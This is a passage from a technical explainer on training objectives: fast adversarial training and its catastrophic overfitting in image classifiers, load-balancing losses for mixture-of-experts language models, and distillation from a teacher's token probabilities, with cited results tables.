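$$\ell(t) = 3t\,e^{-t/2}$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is positive, so FGSM jumps to $t = 8$. The loss there is 0.44, which means the network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.64. After its first step, an attack that moves two units at a time is at $t = 2$, where the loss is 2.21 and the probability is only 0.11.

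Once this has happened, the network rarely recovers by itself. Training lowers the loss only at the points FGSM picks, and those points are now harmless. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss was fairly accurate at the start, but training made it inaccurate by reinforcing any curvature that lowered the loss at those points, whether or not it also lowered the true maximum. The network therefore reaches a low training loss without the robustness that the loss was meant to measure.

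Researchers still disagree about what sets off the collapse:

- Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, blame the fixed step size. Their collapsed network resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed badly at 2/255.
- Pan looked at the parameters instead. Moving from a running average of the parameters to the collapsed ones removed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than about 7.5%, so gradient descent had hardly any slope to push the network back.
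- Zhao and colleagues think that the network learns to treat FGSM's changes as a trigger that reveals the correct class. They added a loss term that pushed those changes away from a common pattern for each class, and the final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34% instead of zero.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that different classes share.

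These accounts may well describe different aspects of the same event. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is an actual intervention, but many unrelated changes to the training also prevent the collapse, so a successful fix only weakly supports the theory behind it.

### What the faster attack saved and what it cost

Wong and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different attacks, running each attack three times. They tested every network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points, a much stronger attack than any used in training.

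| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start shifts each colour value by a random amount, within the limit, before the FGSM step. It adds almost no computation, and here it raised robustness from none to most of what PGD achieved. The best FGSM version still scored 4.6 points below PGD, which is an ordinary loss of performance.

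In the table, FGSM is nearly six times as fast, but the networks are not equally good. When Wong and colleagues measured the time needed to reach 45% accuracy under PGD, FGSM took 6.3 minutes and seven-step PGD took 17.5, a little under three times as long. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used networks small enough for software to calculate robustness exactly. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the software proved that 96.8% of test images were safe from any attack with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training, so the faster objective did no measurable harm there.

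Researchers have tested few changes to an objective this directly. Both objectives were used to train the same architecture on the same data, and the top two rows of the table differ only in where the attack starts. Researchers can also run the slow attack on any finished network, which measures how well the network does on something very close to the reference objective. The comparison with PGD is slightly less controlled, because the PGD runs lasted 40 epochs and the FGSM runs 30. All of these results come from image classifiers, most of them small.

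The random start is less reliable than it first looked. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) used it in training runs planned for 100 epochs, with 25 random seeds, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. In shorter training, they tested the network every ten batches and found that even an apparently healthy run had collapsed and recovered within a few batches, too quickly for end-of-epoch tests to detect. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the random start also fails when the attacker may make larger changes. In their set-up, it worked for changes of up to 8/255, compared with 5/255 for plain FGSM.

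Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, replaced the random start with a learned one. A small three-layer network receives the image and the signs of its gradient, and outputs a starting point for the FGSM step. This network is trained to maximize the classifier's loss, so it adapts as the classifier improves. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, the classifier's accuracy was 48.50% after 83 minutes of training, against 48.68% after 265 minutes for ten-step PGD. Those figures are from each run's best checkpoint. At the end of training, the gap was about one point, while the accuracy of a random-start run had fallen to 0.00%.

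The method calculates two gradients per attack, but the extra gradient alone does not explain the gain, because two-step PGD also calculates two and reached only 44.47% in 77 minutes. The learned start also needed the gradient as an input. When Jia and colleagues gave the small network only the image, the classifier's robustness fell to zero by the end of training. On a much larger classifier, the full method scored 51.17% in 533 minutes, compared with 51.67% in 1,914 minutes for PGD.

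### Checking a small batch with the slow attack

A developer can train on one-step attacks to save compute and occasionally test the network with a multi-step attack. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked a single batch of training images with five-step PGD. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. With 128 images to a batch, an epoch of FGSM training takes about 780 gradient calculations, and the test adds five, or less than 1%.

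Stopping early raised the final accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% for plain FGSM and to 40.38% for the random-start version with the 16/255 step. Both are still more than ten points below PGD, partly because the networks had not finished training.

Li and colleagues used the check to repair the run instead of ending it. Every 20 batches, they tested the network on one batch of held-out validation images. If accuracy under PGD had dropped by more than ten points since the last check, they trained with ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches and then went back to FGSM. This restored robustness, and the recovered network also withstood two other kinds of attack. Since the run no longer had to stop early, it reached 48.43% in 28 minutes.

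Li and colleagues got an even better result by training this way for 70 epochs and then finishing with fewer than ten epochs of PGD. The combination scored 53.09% in 41 minutes, while PGD throughout scored 51.74% in 166 minutes. Part of the gain came from using a smaller limit of 4/255 in the early epochs. When they gave the all-PGD run the same schedule, its score rose to 52.14%, still slightly below the faster method.

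The slow attack used for checking has to be strong enough, because a check too similar to the training attack can fail when that attack does. Pan also tested collapsing networks with three PGD steps of 2/255, and measured accuracy rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the networks.

### Newer methods and remaining failures

Many of the fixes that followed only delayed the collapse. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most of the methods they tried still failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of larger images in 200 classes. One collapsed at epoch 50, and the run recovered when they switched to their own method, which mixes in attacks saved from the previous epoch when the current ones stop working.

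Comparing such methods was difficult because research groups used different networks and settings. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty of them three times each, with the same data, schedule and architecture. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for five of them, with training times for CIFAR-10. NuAT and LIET are two of the strongest one-step methods. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

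| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD version on all three datasets and takes little more than a third of the time on CIFAR-10. The best PGD version is a fairer comparison than plain PGD because the one-step methods also average their parameters over training. Results on a single benchmark can be misleading, since NuAT led the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. Another method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points across its three CIFAR-10 runs.

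Some collapses also don't show up in the benchmark because, from each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images. This amounts to using the slow attack to decide when to stop early, and it explains how plain FGSM can score 37% in this benchmark and zero in Wong and colleagues' table.

Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less compute to measure. One-step training already calculates the gradient at the starting image to make the attack, and it can get the gradient at the attacked image with almost no extra compute while updating the parameters. If the loss surface is nearly straight, the two gradients point in similar directions. In one FGSM run, their similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Their method uses a related measure to shorten the attack's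 steps when the surface starts to bend.

Pan's remedy, published in November 2026, resets the network to its averaged parameters when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Pan applied it to a strong one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the resets, all four runs ended with good robustness, averaging 50.45% under AutoAttack, and each took about half as long as PGD training. In one run, raising the threshold to ten points delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the averaged parameters had deteriorated too, and the network finished at 7.94%.

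Pan calculates that only four good runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets don't work for plain FGSM, because its averaged parameters drift along with the current ones. The check can also miss failures. In one collapsed run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 59% on the validation images, while accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images fell to 26%. Pan attributes the mismatch to memorization and knows of no measurement on the validation images that would have revealed it.

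## Losses that spread work evenly across expert networks

Many large language models use an auxiliary loss in training, mainly to spread work evenly across chips. It adds a penalty to the next-word prediction objective when the model uses a few parts of its network too heavily.

### Experts and the router

An ordinary (dense) language model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks, called experts, side by side in a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store more without computing more per token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with a mixture that has 6.9 billion but also uses 1.3 billion per token. The mixture reached the dense model's final performance in about half the training time. Developers have since built much larger mixtures.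 *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion per token.

The router is a small layer that gives every expert a probability for the current token. The $k$ experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

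Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $p_i(x)$ is the probability of expert $i$, and $E_i(x)$ is that expert's output. (Tiny numerical differences can change which experts come out on top, which causes trouble when separate software generates rollouts for reinforcement learning.)

Developers usually put the experts on different chips, and the layer cannot finish before its busiest expert does. Suppose eight chips hold one expert each, and each token in a batch of 8,000 goes to one expert. If the tokens are spread evenly, every chip processes 1,000. If one expert receives 3,000, the layer takes about three times as long, and the other seven chips sit idle for roughly three quarters of that time.

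Uneven use also reinforces itself. Only the experts chosen to process a token learn from it, so an expert that starts slightly ahead trains on more tokens, improves, and is chosen even more often, while the others barely train.

### The load-balancing loss

The usual remedy is to add a load-balancing loss to the language-modelling loss:

$$L = L_{LM} + \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

$N$ is the number of experts in the layer, $f_i$ is the fraction of routing choices that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave expert $i$ over the same tokens. Each set of numbers, the $f_i$ and the $P_i$, sums to 1. The weight $\alpha$, often 0.01, sets how much balance counts. With perfectly even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$, so $N \sum_i f_i P_i$ is 1.

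The formula needs both quantities because $f_i$ is a count, which small changes in the parameters usually leave unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient on its own. $P_i$ changes smoothly, and the loss rises with it at a rate of $\alpha N f_i$, so training pushes down hardest on the probabilities of the busiest experts.

### Training without the loss

Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model with and without the balancing loss. After only a few billion tokens, the balanced model did better even on the original objective, next-word prediction, measured with the balancing term left out. Without balancing, the router in the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. Later a second expert began to receive some tokens, but the others remained what they call "dead weights", taking up memory and doing nothing.

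The likely reason is that gradient descent gets stuck. The gradient shows how to improve the experts in use, but not how well an unused expert could have handled the same token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the balancing loss depends only on overall usage, so it makes the model try neglected experts without showing which expert would suit a particular token.

Removing the loss does not always cause collapse. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) removed it from a standard model of 0.9 billion parameters. The model's average benchmark score was about the same (47.98%, against 47.53% with the loss), although training was more erratic. When they made each group of four consecutive layers share one router, the model trained smoothly without the loss and averaged 49.62%.

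Muennighoff and colleagues kept the loss in their final model but consider removing it an important research direction. They suspect that forcing the model to use all its experts about equally keeps the experts from specializing in different kinds of text.

### Counting on one chip or across the whole batch

Whether the loss penalizes specialization depends on which tokens are counted. In an example layer with four experts, code uses experts 1 and 2 equally, mathematics uses experts 3 and 4 equally, and the router is confident, so its probabilities match its choices. The table gives $N\sum f_i P_i$ for this layer under several ways of counting.

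| Text in the count | Shares of experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $N\sum f_i P_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Mathematics only | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Half code, half mathematics | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |
| Code only, if code used all four experts evenly | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |

This specialized router scores 1 on the mixed batch but 2 on a code-only sequence, where it can reach 1 only by also sending code to the mathematics experts. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) gives the general rule that the sum equals 1 plus a term for unevenness, and a batch can be even overall while each part of it is uneven.

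In the code-only count, the loss's gradient pushes down the router's probabilities for experts 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, so the router shifts code tokens towards the mathematics experts. In the mixed count, the gradient pushes down all four probabilities equally. Because they must add up to 1, the pushes cancel and the router doesn't change.

Most training software has used something close to the code-only count. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers divide a batch among chips. Each chip receives a micro-batch of at most a few thousand tokens, often from a single kind of source. Common training frameworks calculated the balancing loss separately on each chip and averaged the results. This avoids some communication between chips, but averaging two scores of 2 still gives 2, even if the whole batch is perfectly balanced.

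To fix this, the chips add up how many tokens each expert received in each layer, and each chip combines these shared $f_i$ with its own $P_i$. The average of the chips' losses equals the loss for the whole batch, because the formula is linear in $P_i$. The chips need to exchange only one number per expert. If there are too few chips to process the whole batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over successive micro-batches until the next parameter update.

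Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each kind of count. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Total parameters and training tokens | Sequences counted together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 41.63% | 13.57% | 8.167 |
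| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 512 | 43.48% | 15.31% | 8.038 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 59.99% | 48.07% | 5.778 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 512 | 60.78% | 54.28% | 5.603 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 54.98% | 42.08% | 5.862 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 128 | 57.30% | 46.32% | 5.779 |

Perplexity is the most reliable metric. When Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) repeated a mixture-of-experts run with five random seeds in *Slicing and Dicing*, the language-modelling loss hardly varied, while benchmark scores varied somewhat more.

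A larger count is also less noisy, which might have explained the gain. To check, Qiu and colleagues counted only a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. For the small model, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as with the full count, so the gain came from the variety of the text. Weakening the per-chip loss helped less. Cutting $\alpha$ from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only to 8.154, and cutting it to 0.001 gave 8.159.

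The experts also specialized more with shared counts. With per-chip counts, each expert's share of the tokens looked similar for code, mathematics and English literature, and never exceeded 15%. With shared counts, many experts each handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text went to similar sets of experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code.

Sharing counts across chips slowed the largest model's training by 5.8%, from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds per step. Communication caused about one percentage point of the slowdown, and most of the rest came from chips waiting for each other, because work that is even over a whole batch can still be uneven at any moment. Adding back a per-chip loss at 1% of the main loss's weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. The per-chip shortcut therefore saved about 5% of training time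 but made the model measurably worse.

Switching from per-chip to shared counts partway through a run closed only part of the perplexity gap between the two methods. In 100,000-step runs, perplexity was 7.383 with per-chip counts throughout and 7.199 with shared counts throughout. Switching to shared counts at step 10,000 gave 7.283, and switching at step 50,000 gave 7.322. Routing choices tend to settle early, so using per-chip counts for even the first tenth of a run had a lasting effect.

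### Balancing without an added gradient

Even a well-measured balancing loss adds its own gradient to every update. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call the part of that gradient that conflicts with learning language "interference gradients". A small weight $\alpha$ on the loss leaves the experts unbalanced, while a large one makes the model worse at predicting text.

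Their method drops the loss and gives each expert a bias $b_i$, which the router adds to that expert's score when it picks the top $k$. The bias has no effect on how much weight the expert's output gets. After each batch, a simple rule adjusts it:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar{c}$ is the average over the experts, and $u$ is the step size, usually 0.001. Suppose a token scores 0.60 with an overused expert and 0.58 with an underused one. Each batch lowers the overused expert's bias and raises the other's by 0.001, so the gap shrinks by 0.002. After ten batches the two scores are level, and after eleven the token goes to the underused expert. The rule uses only past batches, because counts from the current text would reveal something about tokens the model has yet to predict.

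Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion. Replacing the auxiliary loss with the bias lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one. Balance improved far more. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average with the auxiliary loss and only 4% more with the bias.

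Wang and colleagues compared the bias with a balancing loss defined on single sequences, so their comparison changed both the method and how much text the count covered. Their results therefore don't show that interference gradients were the problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests the two changes separately. In a model of 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with a per-sequence balancing loss and 2.253 with either the bias or a balancing loss measured over the whole batch. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 2.085 with the per-sequence loss and 2.080 with either of the others. The batch-wide loss did as well as the bias even though it still adds a gradient, so most of the benefit seems to come from counting over more varied text.

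Qiu and colleagues' experiments support this reading. When they updated the bias using counts from only four sequences, perplexity was 8.521, worse than with the ordinary loss. With counts from 512 sequences, it fell to 8.080, close to the 8.038 they got with the loss when it also used 512 sequences.

In other comparisons, the bias method did worse than the ordinary loss. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found that a model with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 64.3% over seven benchmarks with the bias and 66.3% with the ordinary loss. A model with 746 million parameters scored 50.8% with the bias and 54.0% with the ordinary loss. The researchers suggest that small batches may explain the smaller model's result.

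Li and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models of up to 6.6 billion parameters and found that the choice of balancing method mattered much less than the number and size of the experts. No setting was clearly best with up to 128 experts per layer, but with more experts the bias made the models worse, perhaps because its steps were too large. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the average over 512 experts is about 0.002, so a step of 0.001 is about half the average. At every scale, the worst setting was a very weak loss with no bias, which fits the collapse in *OLMoE*.

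### What large models use

The bias method soon spread to very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also uses a very weak per-sequence loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, so Li's survey warns against describing the model as free of any balancing loss. Alibaba's Qwen3 instead balances over the whole batch. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still calls the auxiliary loss the dominant approach for large sparse models.

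Later developers have kept both parts and adjusted the bias rule. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes unstable routing in the first runs of its largest model. The standard rule always moves the bias by the same amount, so the bias can oscillate around the right value without ever reaching it. The team replaced it with a rule that takes smaller steps when the imbalance is small and smooths them over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also warns that routing can become unstable late in training. Its developers hold the step size at 0.001 early in training, then shrink it towards zero. They also use a fairly strong per-sequence loss, with a weight of 0.0005, to keep the experts balanced on text unlike the pretraining data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the bias with a per-sequence loss of twice that weight.

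### When experts choose the tokens

Expert-choice routing also guarantees balance. Each expert selects a fixed number of tokens, instead of each token being assigned to its own choice of experts, so no balancing loss is needed. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 29,400 tokens per second per chip with expert-choice routing and 24,400 with ordinary routing, but the expert-choice model performed worse when trained on the same number of tokens.

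Expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it processes, can also leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict, which the model can then use to predict them. An expert compares all the tokens in a stretch of text before it picks, so whether it takes an early token depends partly on the later ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a model with nine such layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token, the choices can carry more than 50 bits per token, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits.

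To test whether models exploit this leak in practice, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and varied how much text the experts compared at once. With stretches of 512 tokens, where the leak is easiest to use, the loss dropped abnormally, by about 10%. The drop disappeared when they shuffled tokens from different texts before the experts picked. This is a good control because the experts still picked their tokens and did equal work, but the later words were no longer among the tokens they compared.

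Of the effects of these balancing methods, this comes closest to an introduced behaviour. As with the collapsed image classifiers, the model lowered its training loss without learning what the loss was meant to measure. What it learned instead is useless when it writes text, because the later words don't exist yet.

### Abilities and conduct

Nearly all the evidence on balancing concerns speed, performance and specialization. None of these studies tested whether balancing changes how often a model refuses requests, invents facts, or produces toxic or biased text, and there seems to be no published matched comparison that did. The loss depends only on which experts a model uses, not on what it writes, so it wouldn't obviously favour a particular kind of answer. A large effect on these behaviours therefore seems unlikely, but no study has ruled it out.

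Limited evidence suggests that balancing can change a model's mix of abilities. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which uses an unusual architecture, models with almost the same language-modelling loss differed on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts. The model without balancing scored 10.89, and the best of the balanced models scored 15.46. Such a difference can have little effect on average loss because few tokens in ordinary text depend on something thousands of words earlier.

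Strong balancing may also affect some languages more than others. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) tests a method that steers each language or type of data towards particular experts. The steering works under standard balancing, but strong balancing suppresses it. In models trained on several types of data, the steering changes the balancing loss by at most 0.31%. A developer who raises $\alpha$ to keep the chips busier could therefore lose some of the method's benefit for less common languages, and this might barely show in an average over all the training text.

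## Training on a teacher's probabilities instead of the text alone

Distillation changes the target of next-token prediction, whereas a load-balancing loss keeps the target and adds a term. A developer runs an existing capable model, the teacher, over the training text to get its probability for every possible next token. A second and usually smaller model, the student, then learns to match those probabilities. Developers hope the student will reach the same quality as with ordinary next-token prediction, but with less text or compute. Meta and Google pretrained Llama 3.2 and Gemma models this way (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, *Distilled Pretraining*, 2025). A student may also take on its teacher's preferences, even through unrelated data, but research on pretraining has mostly studied how distillation affects the student's abilities.

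The usual loss mixes the two targets:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,[-\log p_S(x)] + \alpha\, D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

Here $x$ is the token that actually came next, $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the teacher's weight. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training, while at $\alpha = 1$ the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

The mixed loss has the same effect as training on one blended target. Suppose the text reads "I work at the hospital", and after "the" the teacher gives 0.4 to "hospital", 0.3 to "gym", 0.2 to "restaurant" and 0.1 to everything else. The text alone sets a target of 1 for "hospital" and 0 for every other word. An equal mix sets 0.7 for "hospital", 0.15 for "gym", 0.1 for "restaurant" and 0.05 for the rest. The student gives every word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each update pushes a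 word's score up in proportion to its target minus the student's current probability, so the push stops when the two are equal.

### What a distribution adds to a single word

A student trained on text alone learns about gyms and restaurants only from many similar sentences. Goyal and colleagues calculate how many examples are enough in a toy language where each word depends only on the one before it, so the student can estimate probabilities by counting. If 20 different words can follow a given word, about 2,000 occurrences of that word bring the expected total error in the 20 probabilities below 0.1. With a perfect teacher, one occurrence is enough because the teacher supplies all 20 probabilities.

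This advantage disappears when only one continuation is right. After "2 + 3 =", the text gives "5" a target of 1, and a perfect teacher would do the same. Real teachers are imperfect, and if one gives "5" a probability of 0.9, an equal mix of the two targets is 0.95. Training then lowers the student's probability for "5" whenever it exceeds 0.95, even though the higher probability is correct.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

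$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next words. It is zero when one word has all the probability and 1.10 nats when three words share it equally. According to Goyal and colleagues, distillation helps with high-entropy predictions, where many words could follow, and has no effect or does slight harm on low-entropy ones.

An experiment with small networks and a vocabulary of 64 tokens tested this. The distilled student learned the high-entropy predictions from fewer examples than the student trained on the text alone, and the two did equally well on the low-entropy ones. Some sequences also contained a trigger token that was always followed by the same token within one sequence but by a different one in the next. The distilled student was worse at looking back to find that token and copying it.

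### Better over sixteen attempts, worse at copying

For their main experiment, the team trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They then trained students with 1 billion parameters on the same tokens, with and without the teacher's probabilities. Distillation raised the average of 14 standard benchmark scores from 32.80 to 34.05, with ten scores rising and three falling. Extra data doesn't explain this gain, because the teacher and students saw the same text. It might explain the gains in earlier distilled models, whose teachers had usually seen far more text than their students.

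The gains were larger when the model could try each problem several times. In a separate set of runs, 1-billion-parameter students trained on 125 billion tokens, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

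| Training | GSM8K, 1 / 16 attempts | MATH, 1 / 16 attempts | MBPP, 1 / 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.96% / 23.35% | 1.00% / 10.80% | 7.85% / 31.56% |
| Teacher's weight 50% | 2.20% / 26.00% | 0.80% / 14.60% | 12.78% / 41.00% |
| Teacher's weight 90% | 3.11% / 26.99% | 1.60% / 17.40% | 13.56% / 40.88% |
| Text alone, twice as much text | 4.40% / 26.97% | 2.40% / 16.30% | 11.94% / 39.56% |

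Distillation hardly changed scores on the mathematics tests when students had one attempt at each problem. With 16 attempts, the student with a 90% teacher weight matched or beat a student trained on twice as much text without a teacher. The teacher, Llama 3.1, had learned from much more data than either student, which may explain part of the gain. In the trillion-token runs, where the teacher had no such advantage, the distilled student still scored higher with 16 attempts, by 33.6% to 31.9% on GSM8K and by 47.6% to 43.9% on MBPP.

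A model can improve its success rate over many attempts without improving it on the first. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If it always answers A, it gets 60% right however often it tries. If it picks A or B at random with equal probability, it gets 50% right on the first attempt, 75% within two and more than 99.9% within 16. A single attempt requires only knowing which answer is likelier, but repeated attempts require reasonable probabilities for all the plausible answers, which a teacher supplies. This also matters for later reinforcement learning, which needs some attempts to succeed.

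Distillation helped less, and sometimes hurt, on tasks that depend on copying from the prompt. Language models do much of this copying with induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. Goyal and colleagues tested models on finding scattered facts in a long text, answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge, and answering ordinary questions about a passage. The distilled student's advantage shrank as the training text grew. At a trillion tokens, it was behind the ordinary student on the first two tests but still ahead on the third.

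The benchmark average alone would not have shown this change in the mix of abilities. The team corrected part of it by dropping the teacher's term at the 15% of positions where the teacher's entropy was lowest, so that the student learned those tokens from the text alone. Copying improved on both tests, and the benchmark average fell only slightly, from 34.05 to 33.98. Dropping the term at 30% of positions improved copying on only one of the tests and lowered the average to 33.50.

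A distilled model can still be good at simple retrieval. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that learned from a teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. It scored 100% on a standard test of finding a fact in a long text. Llama 3.2 1B scored 96.8%, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Facts the teacher is unsure about

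Whether distillation helps a model learn facts seems to depend on how many it has already learned. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining with mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, for a 1-billion-parameter student. The pretraining runs started from random parameters and lasted 100 billion tokens. The mid-training runs started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and added 60 billion. In this study, both stages used the same mixture of web pages, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and instructions, so a difference in data cannot explain the results.

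In pretraining, a moderate teacher weight improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, reasoning still improved, but every distilled student recalled fewer facts than the student trained on the text alone. This held for teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, every teacher weight tried, and both directions of the KL divergence. A smaller student from another model family, SmolLM2, showed the same pattern with more noise.

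The table gives average scores with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. "Later training" means supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning, all without a teacher. Plain distillation gives the text and the teacher equal weight.

| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after later training | Recall after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
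| None (starting point) | 10.5% | 27.2% | – | – |
| Text alone | 26.1% | 30.3% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Plain distillation | 36.1% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| Goyal and colleagues' fix | 32.2% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 27.3% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% | 28.2% |

Recall rose by 1.8 points in the student trained with plain distillation and by 3.1 points in the student trained on the text alone. The distilled student fell short only on questions where it had to produce the answer itself. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.3% for the student trained on the text alone.

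To explain this, He and colleagues took questions with known answers, measured the teacher's entropy at the first token of each answer, and sorted the questions by entropy into five equal groups. By the start of mid-training, the student already knew 67% of the answers in the lowest-entropy group and only 5% in the highest, so the facts it still had to learn were mostly those on which the teacher's probabilities were widely spread. A student that starts from random parameters still has all the low-entropy facts to learn, and distillation did better than text alone on those facts.

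Suppose the text contains the right name, the teacher gives that name a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.01. Ordinary training has a target of 1, so it pushes the name's score up by 0.99. The teacher's target pushes it up by only 0.29. For an equal mix, the push relative to ordinary training is

$$\frac{0.5 \times (1 - 0.01) + 0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.01)}{1 - 0.01} = \frac{0.64}{0.99} = 0.65$$

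The ratio falls as the student learns. Once the student gives the right name a probability of 0.3, the mixed loss pushes it up half as hard as ordinary training does. At 0.65 the push is zero, and above that the mixed loss pushes the probability down, while ordinary training still pushes it up. These figures use unmodified probabilities, whereas He and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which flattens both distributions before the comparison. For the highest-entropy facts, they found that distillation pushed about half as hard as ordinary training.

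Their remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where its entropy is lowest, and the student learns the rest from the text alone. Reasoning improved by another 8.6 points over plain distillation, and recall came within a point of ordinary training. The method averages the loss over each group separately and adds the two averages, so each distilled token counts four times as much as an ordinary one. This extra weight explains some of the improvement in reasoning. Weighting all tokens equally lowered reasoning by 5.4 points and raised recall by about one. Keeping the extra weight but picking the 20% at random lowered reasoning by 6.5 points.

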